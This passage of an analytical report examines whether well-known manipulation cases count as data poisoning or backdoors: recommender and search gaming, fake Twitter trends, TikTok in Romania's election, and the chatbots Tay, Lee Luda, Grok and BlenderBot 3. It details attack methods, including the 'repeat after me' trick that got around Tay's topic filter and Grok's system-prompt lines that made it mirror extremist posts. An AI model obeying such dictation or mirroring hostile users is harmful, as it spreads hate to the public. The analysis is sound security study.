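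The attack works because hardly anyone had looked at either book. If the books had 100,000 and 20,000 viewers, with 1,000 in common, the similarity would also start at about 0.022, but the same fifty accounts would raise it only to 0.023. Rare words made the Berkeley group's attack on SpamBayes effective for a similar reason.

### Amazon's unwanted pairing, December 2002

On Friday 6 December 2002, Amazon removed a sex manual for gay men from a list on its page for *Six Steps to Spiritual Revival*, by the American televangelist Pat Robertson. The list showed what else customers who shopped for Robertson's book had shopped for. According to Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!*, which summarised a report by the technology news site CNET, software generated the list by tracking what visitors looked at and bought.

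Amazon's spokeswoman, Patty Smith, said that the company had investigated and that the pairing was not the result of "hundreds of customers going to the same items". Christianity Today's *Seeking not to offend, Bush's holiday season doesn't leave anyone out* concluded that someone had tampered with the recommendations. Seven years later, Van Roy and Yan's *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) also called it manipulation, but cited the same CNET report. The case therefore rests almost entirely on one statement from Amazon.

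That statement rules out a crowd of ordinary shoppers, but it doesn't specify how many accounts were involved, what they did, or whether anyone planned the pairing. A few pranksters could have produced it if both books had few visitors, and other people may then have strengthened it by accident. In a discussion on the website MetaFilter, *Amazon doctors recommendations* (2002), one user said a friend had sent him the address of Robertson's page. If the software counted page views, everyone who followed such a link and clicked on the manual out of curiosity would have made the two books look more alike.

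An odd recommendation wasn't proof of tampering, since Amazon itself posted a joke on the same page that customers who wear clothes also shop for clean underwear.

Amazon's software learned the original pairing, at least in the loose sense in which a spam filter learns by counting words, because it inferred that two products were related and showed the link to other customers. After Amazon removed the link, pranksters moved to a section of the page where customers make suggestions directly, and no software learned from those suggestions.

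### How many fake customers a recommender can tolerate

Van Roy and Yan asked whether a better algorithm could resist this kind of manipulation. Amazon, Netflix and YouTube used "nearest neighbour" methods, which predict what a customer will like from the histories of similar customers. An attacker can exploit this by creating many accounts that rate most products as honest people would but give top marks to the product being promoted. The honest-looking ratings make the fake accounts "neighbours" of real customers.

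The two researchers proved that another class of algorithms, which they called linear, is much harder to mislead. The predictions of a linear algorithm are a weighted mixture of what it would predict from the honest ratings alone and from the fake ratings alone. As a customer rates more products, the algorithm gets better evidence of which set describes that customer, and it gives the fake ratings less weight. If manipulators supply a fraction $r$ of the data and the customer has already rated $n$ products, then

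$$\text{distortion} \le \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

For yes-or-no ratings, the average loss in accuracy is at most the square root of half this bound. If 10% of the ratings are fake and each customer has rated 21 products, the loss is at most about 5 percentage points, so a system that would have been right 80% of the time is still right at least about 75% of the time. If half the ratings are fake, each customer must have rated 139 products for the same guarantee.

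Van Roy and Yan also inserted fake ratings into real data from Netflix. The nearest-neighbour method exceeded the bound by a wide margin, while the two more robust methods stayed below it. But the guarantee covers only the average over all the products a customer rates. An algorithm can do well on that average while being badly wrong about the one book an attacker wants to promote.

### Google bombs

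Google bombing exploited Google's use of the words in a link as evidence of what the linked page was about. If enough people linked to a page with the same phrase, the page could appear in searches for that phrase. The best-known target was President George W. Bush, whose page came up in searches for "miserable failure". A marketing blogger pointed out in *Click Here for Googlebombs* (2007) that the phrase never appeared on the page, so the links were almost certainly responsible.

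Google (2007) called these attacks pranks and said they rarely affected common searches. They worked partly because no relevant page existed for the targeted phrase, which made it a data void. Google knew of fewer than a hundred well-known examples and had not considered them urgent. It acted because people increasingly assumed the results were Google's own opinion, or that its staff had written them by hand.

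Google could have edited a hundred results by hand, but it wanted a method that would work in many languages. In January 2007 it introduced an algorithm that usually replaced the target page with articles and discussions about the prank.

Google's fix used one algorithm to detect Google bombs and another to reduce their effect, according to a statement by Google engineer Matt Cutts quoted on a webmasters' forum (tedster, 2009, *Googlebomb Algo*). The second algorithm ran all the time, but the first had to process Google's whole index of the web, and the company ran it only five or six times in 2008. A new Google bomb could therefore work until the next detection run.

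Old pranks could also return. In January 2008 a search for "failure" brought up a White House page again, and Cutts explained in *Detecting Googlebombs* that the latest run of the detector hadn't flagged the word. A year later, Cutts (2009) reported in *Detecting New "Googlebombs"* that the same search had briefly returned President Obama's biography. The old links to Bush's biography now redirected to Obama's, so nobody needed to create new ones.

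The pranksters added entries to the record of links that Google's ranking formula used, but they didn't change a trained model. Their phrase was attached to a web address, not to Bush, so the prank could pass from one president to the next.

### Fake trends on Twitter

Twitter's list of trending topics showed which words and hashtags were suddenly popular. Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019), in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, discovered that people were putting topics on this list with tweets that almost nobody saw. ("Astroturfing" means faking a grassroots movement.)

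The team started with a decoy account. They signed it up for a scheme that promised free followers but actually collected passwords, and the account soon began to tweet on its own. Over six months it posted 563 tweets that it then quickly deleted. Each contained the phrase that the attackers wanted to promote and a few random Turkish words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". The attack worked like this:

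1. The attacker makes many accounts, some fake and some stolen, tweet the phrase at almost the same time.
2. The accounts delete their tweets, usually within ten minutes.
3. Twitter refreshes its list, still counts the deleted tweets, and shows the phrase as a trend.
4. The attacker's customer can then post the first tweets that people find when they click on it.

The deletions also hid the activity from the owners of stolen accounts, who might otherwise have noticed strange tweets in their name.

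To measure the scale of the attacks, the researchers searched an archive of 1% of all tweets. They labelled a sample of trends by hand and built a simple classifier that looked for at least four deleted tweets of random words, equivalent to about 400 on the full site. In their test data it produced no false alarms and found 98.9% of the attacks. It identified 32,895 attacked trends in Turkey between June 2015 and September 2019, involving 19,485 different phrases and 108,682 participating accounts.

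The team estimated that 94.8% of these attacks succeeded, but warned that their method could only detect attacks that used a fairly large number of accounts. In the summer of 2019, attacks accounted for an average of 47.5% of the phrases that reached Turkey's daily top five, and 19.7% of those that reached the worldwide top ten. The Turkish figure peaked at 68.4% four days before Istanbul repeated its mayoral election that June.

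The evidence that the attacks caused the trends is unusually good. In about 71% of the cases that the team followed in real time, the attackers had deleted all their tweets before the phrase reached the trends list, so anyone who checked the site then would have found nothing to explain the trend. Elmas and colleagues concluded that attacks had created at least 90.6% of the trends from scratch. That figure is slightly high because it includes every trend for which deleted tweets made up at least half of the earlier discussion, and some of the remaining tweets may have been genuine.

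Getting onto the list didn't guarantee public attention. A hashtag advertising a café attracted only the fake accounts. "Syrians get out", which also began with an attack, provoked a large argument among real users that kept the topic active after the original tweets had gone.

According to the researchers, Twitter calculated trends from recent tweets, so the attackers had to inflate the count again for each new phrase. The obvious fix was to stop counting deleted tweets. The researchers told Twitter about the problem in July 2019 and June 2020, but the attacks were still going on in February 2021.

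### A controlled test with playlists

None of these cases shows how easily outsiders could change a modern recommender that actually learns. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested this with a hypothetical group of music fans who each add a new song to one of their own playlists to get a streaming service to recommend it.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner used a public version of a model that the streaming company Deezer had deployed to all its users. The model converts each song into a list of numbers, combines the lists for a playlist's songs into one, and recommends the songs whose numbers match it best. They trained the model on 980,000 Spotify playlists and let the fans control between 10 and 20,000 playlists. They then measured how often the model recommended the song for playlists it hadn't seen.

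The study's main measure was amplification, $S(\alpha)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of playlists the fans control and $S(\alpha)$ is the fraction of test playlists for which the model recommends the new song. An amplification of 1 means that the song is as common in the recommendations as in the training data.

The song's position mattered a great deal. When 200 fans inserted it at a random place, the model never recommended it. Putting it at the same early position in every playlist also failed, even with 2,000 playlists. But when each of the 200 fans put the song right after the least popular song in their playlist, amplification averaged about 23.

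This worked because a recommender shows only the songs at the top of its ranking. One or two examples may be enough to get a new song there after a song that hardly anyone has saved, whereas after a famous song it has to compete with thousands of others that people already play next.

Larger groups did better with the opposite approach, putting the new song just before a popular one. This required enough playlists to compete with existing habits, but a group that controlled 2% of all playlists reached an amplification of about 10, compared with about 1.8 for songs that were naturally that common.

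The main result was that very small groups achieved an amplification of up to 25, which was 40 times what an average song with the same number of appearances received. The absolute effect was much smaller than these multiples suggest. For a group with 0.025% of the playlists, an amplification of 25 means the model recommended the song for about 0.6% of test playlists.

The smallest groups also knew exactly how often every song appeared in the training data, which real fans would have to estimate. When the researchers instead used play counts copied from Spotify's website, a group with 1% of the playlists kept over 85% of its advantage, but a group with 0.1% kept only about half, and an even smaller group might keep less.

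Unlike the Amazon case, this experiment clearly shows that a learned model changed, and why. The researchers retrained the model with the altered playlists, and the song had not appeared in the original data. They found almost no damage to other recommendations, which helps the fans but would also help an attacker with worse motives avoid notice. They acknowledge that one person with many playlists could use the same method. Their data contained no sign that anyone had done so, and they didn't test the method on a live service.

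### TikTok and Romania's presidential election

The most consequential claim of this kind concerns Romania, where Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right independent, unexpectedly won the most votes in the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024. Many people attributed his success to TikTok. Two days later, Romania's broadcasting council complained to the European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act against the largest platforms. *România a cerut târziu reuniune cu giganții IT, prin intermediul CE* (Lefterescu, 2026) points out that several other countries had asked the Commission for meetings with the platforms before their elections that year, but Romania asked only after the vote.

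Romanian authorities also sent the Commission intelligence documents. According to Dumitrescu's *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier later said these described massive disinformation campaigns on TikTok that bots had amplified. By 6 December the Commission was also discussing signs that accounts in other EU countries had targeted Romanians abroad. This is evidence of an organised attempt to change what ordinary users saw, but measuring its effect would require data that TikTok holds.

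Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024. The ruling is sometimes cited as proof that bots manipulated TikTok's recommendation algorithm, but it doesn't establish this, because a court can annul an election without determining how the algorithm ranked videos.

TikTok published its own account on 2 April 2025. In 2024 it removed six covert influence networks targeting Romanian audiences, according to Income Magazine's *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*. Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok după alegerile din România* reports that the company had removed more than 5,500 pieces of election-related content since late October.

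TikTok said that a network of 27,217 accounts belonging to a seller of fake engagement had tried to promote Georgescu and a political party, AUR, by posting large numbers of comments. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) dates this activity to December 2024, after the first round. If the network was active only then, it can't explain why Georgescu won that round.

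Who paid is still in dispute, and the number does not settle that either. A company that sells fake comments will usually sell them to anyone, so the customer could be a candidate's own campaign, an enthusiastic supporter or a foreign government. The accounts would look much the same in each case.

#### From fake comments to a changed feed

In a separate investigation, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed relies on signs of interest such as views and likes. Ora de Sibiu's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală* (2026) reports the Commission's view that the system prioritises watch time over a user's request to see less of something. TikTok says the Commission has misrepresented how the platform works.

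Even if the Commission is right, the fake accounts would have affected voters' feeds only if their activity led TikTok's system to predict that real people would enjoy Georgescu's videos. Otherwise, a bot that watched the videos would only be shown more of them itself. The prediction could come from a simple count of comments and likes, or from a model that learns from them. Nobody has published evidence of which happened in Romania, or of whether the false activity made much difference compared with that of genuine supporters.

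TikTok could test this by recalculating its rankings without the suspect accounts and comparing how many real users would have seen the videos with how many did. The European Commission might be able to run the same test, because its formal proceedings allow it to request access to algorithms, and it ordered TikTok on 5 December 2024 to preserve relevant data.

#### The Commission's case

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok over election risks on 17 December 2024. According to Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), they cover TikTok's recommender and the risk that coordinated or automated accounts could manipulate it, as well as the company's policy on political advertisements and paid political content. The Commission is also examining whether TikTok took enough account of Romania's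 language and regional circumstances.

The Commission suspects TikTok of failing to assess and reduce these risks. Lefterescu summarises the allegation more broadly, saying that TikTok allowed manipulation of its algorithms in Georgescu's favour. TikTok could have broken the law by taking too few precautions even if the fake accounts achieved very little.

Progress has been slow. In January 2026 the Commission said it was still collecting facts and data, and two Romanian members of the European Parliament complained about the delay. A week later a spokesman praised TikTok as very cooperative, according to Європейська правда's *ЄС відзначив співпрацю TikTok у розслідуванні втручання у вибори у Румунії* (2026). Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România* reports that in October 2026 Regnier told Romanian journalists that the investigation was continuing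 and that every later election in Europe was now contributing to it.

The law sets no deadline for the Commission to finish its investigation. By 6 November 2026 the Commission had issued preliminary findings against TikTok on researchers' access to data, addictive design, the protection of minors and the "For You" feed's effects on mental health. Ora de Sibiu lists no preliminary findings on elections. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

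### How close these cases come to a backdoor

The playlist experiment clearly changed the system's parameters. Amazon's pairing did so only if a table of similarities counts as parameters. Google's record of links and Twitter's tally of tweets are not parameters. Whether TikTok's parameters changed isn't public.

Google bombs looked much like backdoors. The pranksters chose a specific phrase, ordinary searches worked normally, and anyone who knew the phrase could produce the result at will. But Google bombs involved no learned behaviour, and the pranksters did not want secrecy because the joke depended on people trying it. The playlist song also appeared mainly in certain contexts, but the fans wanted strangers to encounter it without any special action. The attackers on Twitter could promote almost any phrase whenever they liked, but each phrase needed a new burst of tweets, so they had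 planted nothing for a trigger to activate. The reported activity in Romania promoted a candidate and a party, with no sign of a trigger.

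## Microsoft's Tay, March 2016

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it about sixteen hours later, after it posted a stream of racist and sexist tweets. Tay has since become a standard example of data poisoning, but whether it is a good example depends on how it produced those tweets, which Microsoft never explained.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March. The company gave it the slang of a teenage girl and hoped it would entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and on material from professional comedians. Microsoft promised that the more people chatted with Tay, the smarter it would get.

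TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016) puts Tay's first tweet at 1:14 pm but gives no time zone. TechCabal is a Nigerian website, and 1:14 pm in Lagos was 8:14 am in New York. Tay signed off just after midnight, so an 8:14 am start fits the usual figure of sixteen hours online.

A few hours after the launch, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reported that users of a similar board, 8chan, also took part. Other people joined in once they saw they could get Tay to tweet almost anything, so not all of the provocation was organised.

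The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) put Tay's output at more than 96,000 tweets. Over sixteen hours, Tay tweeted about 100 times a minute, far too often for Microsoft's staff to read the tweets before they appeared. The company deleted many of the worst ones and, according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, blocked the users who had provoked them. The deletions left outsiders relying on screenshots that didn't always show what Tay was replying to.

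Microsoft gave three explanations in two days. In a statement on 24 March, it called Tay a machine learning project and said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In another, quoted in DW's *A racist machine*, it blamed a coordinated effort by some users to "abuse Tay's commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, and that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but made a "critical oversight" for this one.

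BBC's *Tay* (2016) pointed out that Lee didn't say what the vulnerability was, and Microsoft never published the details. Of the three explanations, only the 24 March statement about a machine learning project links the offensive tweets to learning. The other two would fit a badly designed feature just as well.

Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later, Tay came back online. Microsoft said it had done this by accident during testing (Fortune, 2016). Tay tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers until Microsoft made the account private. The repeated sentence was presumably a stock reply to users who sent too many messages, so at least some of Tay's tweets probably didn't come from a learned model. Microsoft later replaced Tay with a more cautious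 chatbot called Zo.

### "Repeat after me"

Users dictated many of Tay's worst tweets. A user tweeted "repeat after me" at Tay, Tay replied that it would do its best, the user sent a sentence, and Tay posted it. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), an essay on a security blog, describes how users then took a screenshot of the final tweet, which on its own looked like Tay's opinion.

BuzzFeed News found a user who first tried to provoke an antisemitic remark from Tay through ordinary conversation. Tay replied that it didn't comment on such issues. The user then dictated the remark using "repeat after me". Tay evidently had some protection against offensive subjects, but it didn't cover dictated text.

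A chatbot can copy a user's sentence without learning from it. Fortune (2016) compared Tay to SmarterChild, a chatbot from around 2000 that also repeated users' statements to keep them talking.

IEEE Spectrum says that Microsoft had built the "repeat after me" function into Tay, but Lee's apology doesn't mention it. Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016) claims to have found its origin in ALICE, a free chatbot that works from hand-written rules. An old set of ALICE rules contained entries for "repeat after me" and "repeat this". But when the blogger tried both phrases on a public version of ALICE, only "repeat this" produced an echo, while "repeat after me", the phrase that worked on Tay, produced three dots. Any programmer could also have written such a rule from scratch. The flyingpenguin essay calls this evidence "scientific proof", which is much too strong.

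Users also exploited a game in which Tay circled a face in a photograph and added a caption. They sent it pictures of Hitler. The essay *TayAndYou*, published on the machine-learning blog Smerity.com, says Tay had only a few of these captions. A harmless caption could become offensive just because of the face a user chose, again without Tay learning anything.

### How a chatbot composes a reply

Tay also composed replies that nobody had dictated. Microsoft released no details of the model, but *TayAndYou* suggests that it was probably a recurrent neural network, a type of model that reads and writes text one piece at a time. Such a model builds a reply $r$ from words $w_1, \dots, w_m$ with probability

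$$P_\theta(r \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}, c)$$

A user has complete control over the tweets Tay is answering. If someone writes contemptuously about feminism, contemptuous replies become more likely, because similar tweets often got such replies in the training data. This effect requires no change in the model's parameters, and it doesn't carry over to the next user's conversation.

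Poisoning would change the model's parameters, $\theta$. For users' tweets to do this, Microsoft would have had to keep training the model on them while it was running, which researchers call online learning. A stranger who asked a polite question might then have got a nastier answer in the evening than in the morning.

A chatbot can also store what users write and repeat it to other people. One user's insult could then reach a stranger without any change to the model's parameters $\theta$, as with false notes planted in an assistant's memory files.

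Finally, the model may have learned an offensive reply before its launch. *TayAndYou* gives the example of an earlier Google chatbot that nobody had attacked. It was trained on film and television subtitles, and when someone asked it what was immoral, it answered, "the fact that you have a child". It was producing something like film dialogue, which people read as an opinion.

### The tweets that nobody dictated

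In the best-known example, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum treats this as evidence that Tay had absorbed language from the trolls. But people were arguing about Hitler and atheism online long before Tay, so all or most of the sentence could have come from the original training data. It could also have come from a tweet that another user sent that day, and we can't determine the source from the reply alone.

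When asked "Did the Holocaust happen?", Tay answered "It was made up" and added a clapping emoji, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. The same words could answer a question about almost any rumour, so a model that had learned common replies to "Did it happen?" could have produced them without having seen any Holocaust denial.

The Verge found two tweets about Caitlyn Jenner, who had recently come out as a transgender woman, that no user had dictated to Tay. One called her a hero and a "stunning, beautiful woman", while the other denied that she was a real woman. Within fifteen hours Tay also called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and announced "i love feminism now". If thousands of hostile messages had been steadily retraining the model, its replies should have become more consistently hostile. The mixed replies look more like the output of a model that repeats whatever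 people on Twitter tend to write, or follows the tone of each user. They don't rule out online learning, because Tay was also getting friendly messages.

The clearest sign of a lasting change in Tay's behaviour during the day comes from its replies about Gamergate, an online campaign that harassed women in the video game industry. Some users tried persistently to get Tay to support it, and one of them got the reply "i think i do". Later, Tay gave several users almost the same answer, that "Gamer Gate sux" and all genders are equal. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) took this as a sign that Microsoft's staff had stepped in. If so, the change came from an edit by Microsoft rather than from users' messages.

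For some of Tay's most widely quoted tweets, the press reports don't show whether a user dictated the words or merely steered the conversation in that direction. Fortune printed one that claimed "Bush did 9/11" and praised Hitler, and IEEE Spectrum quoted one that wished feminists dead, but neither included the preceding message.

### Why the security catalogues call it poisoning

PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* reproduces the entry on Tay in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, which lists the case under "Poison Training Data". According to the entry, Tay's machine learning let conversations influence the bot directly, and a coordinated flood of abuse eventually led it to generate similar abuse. Textbooks also treat Tay as a case of poisoning, and eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?* uses it to introduce the subject to students.

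There are decent reasons to consider the Tay incident a case of poisoning. The attackers wanted to corrupt Tay, Microsoft had advertised that it would learn from its users, and it posted offensive tweets that nobody had dictated. On 24 March, Microsoft itself connected the inappropriate replies with learning. If the company did train Tay on incoming tweets, poisoning would be the obvious result.

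Microsoft's descriptions of how Tay learned are ambiguous. Before the launch, Microsoft researcher Kati London told BuzzFeed News that Tay got smarter the more a person talked to it. Walker (2016), in the magazine Reason, quotes her more fully, and there "smarter" refers to how "she can speak to you in a way that's more appropriate". That could mean remembering facts about each user, which doesn't require retraining the model for everyone.

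A Microsoft spokeswoman also said that the company would use whatever Tay learned to "inform future products", so Microsoft may have planned to collect conversations and train on them later. Lee's apology is consistent with this. He wrote that Microsoft expected "to learn more and for the AI to get better" through interaction, but did not say when the improvements would happen. If so, Microsoft shut Tay down before the trolls' messages could affect its parameters.

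Reporters filled this gap with guesses. PCWorld's report on the apology said "many believe" that Tay learned the phrases it parroted after "repeat after me" and added them to its vocabulary. BuzzFeed News stated the same idea as fact. This is plausible, because a program that saves its own conversations for training would also save the dictated sentences. The best evidence would be a sentence that one user dictated and Tay later used, unprompted, with someone else. BuzzFeed News, The Verge and IEEE Spectrum don't report such a case.

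Tay also fits MITRE's definition poorly. *Poison Training Data* describes attackers who change a dataset to plant vulnerabilities that may be hard to detect and that a trigger activates later, whereas Tay's problems were obvious within hours.

### Why sceptics call it parroting

The flyingpenguin essay makes the most sweeping claim on the other side, that the abuse "had nothing to do with learning". Its author says that he analysed tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and that dictation almost always caused the objectionable ones. Readers can't check this estimate because he posted only a small sample, which he admits was not random. The Verge also searched the tweets, but concluded only that many of the nastiest were copies. The essay dismisses the Gervais reply as an illogical exchange, but dictation can't explain that reply, however common it was elsewhere.

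*TayAndYou* offers a better explanation for such cases. It claims that the training data was already toxic and that many of Tay's most notorious replies were near-copies of old tweets. Its one example is a witty, inoffensive reply that duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, which points to data from before Tay's launch. This is the only traced match in any of these accounts. The essay asserts that most of the other replies would turn out the same way but doesn't list them.

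If *TayAndYou* is right, the model had learned from ordinary public nastiness that Microsoft gathered and failed to remove enough of, and nobody had planted it to corrupt the model. The company said that it had "modeled, cleaned and filtered" the data, and Lee mentioned "a lot of filtering" before the launch. BuzzFeed News' sources at Microsoft confirmed that there were filters for vulgarity. A filter for swear words wouldn't have caught the Gervais reply, which contains none. *TayAndYou* argues that Microsoft could at least have filtered out anything that discussed Hitler.

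Sinders (2016) drew on her work as a chatbot researcher to reach a similar conclusion in *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design*, blaming Microsoft's design and testing. Her criticism is compatible with either explanation, since letting strangers retrain a chatbot without checks would also be a serious design mistake.

The sceptics have the better case for most of the tweets that caused the scandal. For the tweets that users did not dictate, old training data seems at least as likely an explanation as the trolls' messages. Only Microsoft could settle the matter, by putting the same questions, in fresh conversations, to the version of Tay it launched in the morning and the version it shut down at midnight. If the midnight version gave clearly more hostile answers, that would show the day's messages had changed it. Microsoft could also search the original data for the sentence about Gervais.

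### Why XiaoIce didn't collapse

Microsoft had been running another public chatbot, XiaoIce, in China since 2014, and Lee wrote that some 40 million people were using it. He described Tay as a test of whether a similar chatbot would be as popular in a "radically different cultural environment". According to BuzzFeed News, Microsoft had also released a similar bot in Japan and had seen nothing like the attack on Tay in either country.

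The BBC suggested that Western users couldn't resist the temptation to corrupt a chatbot. Culture may have mattered, but comparing Tay with XiaoIce can't separate its effect from that of the software. If XiaoIce had learned directly from everything its users wrote, a few thousand hostile people among 40 million could have caused trouble at any time. Its survival suggests that it didn't learn this way, that Microsoft filtered it better than Tay, or that no large group had tried to corrupt it. Lee didn't say in his apology whether XiaoIce had a "repeat after me" function or how much of its software Tay used.

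Microsoft had run XiaoIce, a very popular chatbot, for well over a year without a similar disaster. That may also explain how Lee's team overlooked the vulnerability, because XiaoIce's users weren't trying to break it and so were a poor guide to how attackers would behave.

### How close Tay comes to a backdoor

Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether Tay's parameters changed. The flyingpenguin essay calls "repeat after me" a backdoor, and it does resemble one, because anyone who knew the phrase could use it to make Tay post things it otherwise avoided. But the function was apparently part of Tay from the start, and there is no sign that Tay learned it from the attackers. The essay uses "backdoor" in the older sense of a way in that the developers left open. Learning might explain the tweets that users did not dictate, but those had no known trigger. They appeared in ordinary conversations,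 whereas a model with a learned backdoor behaves normally unless it is triggered.

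## Chatbots corrupted by their users after Tay, 2016 to 2026

Most well-known chatbots since Tay have kept their parameters fixed while people talk to them. Developers who want a model to learn from users save the conversations or ratings, filter them to some extent, and retrain the model later. Training on user data is therefore usually not the cause when a new chatbot says something appalling in its first few days.

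Some developers also blocked certain topics. Zo, which Microsoft released after Tay, tended to change the subject when users brought up politics or religion. Blocking topics keeps a chatbot out of embarrassing conversations, but it doesn't protect a model that later trains on those conversations.

As with Tay, people can corrupt a single conversation, text that the chatbot has stored, or the model that everyone uses. Only corrupting the model counts as poisoning. The stored text is now often a memory of one user. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, for example, summarised what a person had just told it (such as "I have a black cat") and could consult the summary later (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022). A false entry in such a memory affects only that user.

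### Lee Luda, 2021

On 23 December 2020, the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. It attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger before the company took it down in January 2021, according to Agence France-Presse. By then it had told one user that it hated lesbians and another that Black people looked disgusting.

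The Korea Times (2021) reported that some users had drawn Luda into sexually explicit conversations and then explained online how they had "trained" it to say such things. Scatter Lab's chief executive rejected the apparent parallel with Tay. In an article preserved by the AI Incident Database, he said that Luda would not immediately learn from users' conversations and that the company would gradually introduce suitable training signals.

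This claim comes only from the company, but the rest of the evidence supports it. A recipe that works for anyone who follows it is a way of steering a conversation. If users had retrained Luda, people who had never seen the recipe should have started getting sexual replies too.

Before Luda's launch, Scatter Lab had trained it on about 10 billion messages from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app. It got them through Science of Love, an app that analysed couples' messages to estimate their affection for each other. Asia Business Daily's *'Iruda' Engulfed in Discrimination and Hate Controversy* reported suspicions that Luda was revealing names and addresses from these private conversations, which led the privacy regulator to investigate. About 400 people sued, according to The Korea Herald's *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection* (2021).

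If Luda did repeat people's addresses, some of its replies must have come almost directly from the couples' old messages. That doesn't prove that the hateful replies did too, but it makes those messages a better explanation for them than the trolls. *TayAndYou* had proposed the same explanation for Tay with much less evidence.

### Grok, July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Like Tay, it was replying to people in public.

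xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the model produced its replies. In a statement reprinted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), it said that old code had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok susceptible to X users' existing posts, including extremist ones. It described the fault as "independent of the underlying language model".

The fault lay in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer puts before every conversation, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in Willison (2025), the company ran experiments, including ablations (tests that remove one part at a time), and identified three harmful instructions. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending politically correct people. Another told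 it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to answer like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

The instruction about tone is enough to explain how users' posts could affect Grok even if it learned nothing from them. Grok matched the tone of an extremist post in its reply, and the next person to write one could get the same result.

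NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) pointed to an instruction from the previous weekend for Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the instruction that Tuesday. Musk put more of the responsibility on users, saying Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate, according to PolitiFact.

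Removing instructions one by one is the right way to find which ones caused the problem, but outsiders have to rely on xAI's account of the results. The company had an incentive to blame the prompt, since a few bad lines are easier to fix than a bad model. Grok's later improvement doesn't settle whether the prompt was to blame, because xAI also said on 8 July that it was blocking hate speech before Grok posted and that users' reports helped it to "update the model", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

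The underlying model also mattered. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that developers initially train language models on unfiltered text from the internet. A model can follow an instruction to match an extremist's tone only if it has already learned how extremists write.

### BlenderBot 3, 2022

Meta trained its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on conversations with the public. It released the 175-billion-parameter model as a demonstration for American adults on 5 August 2022. Within days people were sharing some of its strange replies, and Fortune (2022) described a screenshot in which it appeared to claim that Jews were overrepresented among America's super-rich.

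BlenderBot 3 hadn't learned the claim from the public. Shuster and colleagues explain that the model learned only in large, separate batches and did "not update online". The claim must have come from its earlier training, the conversation, or a web page, since the chatbot could search the internet before answering.

Meta had also added a classifier and a keyword list to check both the user's message and BlenderBot's reply. If either looked unsafe, the chatbot changed the subject.

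Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) gives early results from feedback on 260,000 of the chatbot's messages. Users flagged 0.11% of them as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic. (The original launch text had put rude or inappropriate replies at 0.16%.)

These low figures measure how often users complained, not how often the chatbot was offensive. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, later asked paid workers to judge a sample of its replies. The workers considered 1.1% inappropriate, about ten times the share that users had flagged. They also rated 45.8% of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate as good. User reports are therefore noisy training data even when nobody is trolling.

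#### What happened when Meta trained on the conversations

Xu and colleagues studied 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They classified 60,128 of them, or 26%, as adversarial because a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages. Some of these users were abusive, while others were testing what the chatbot could do.

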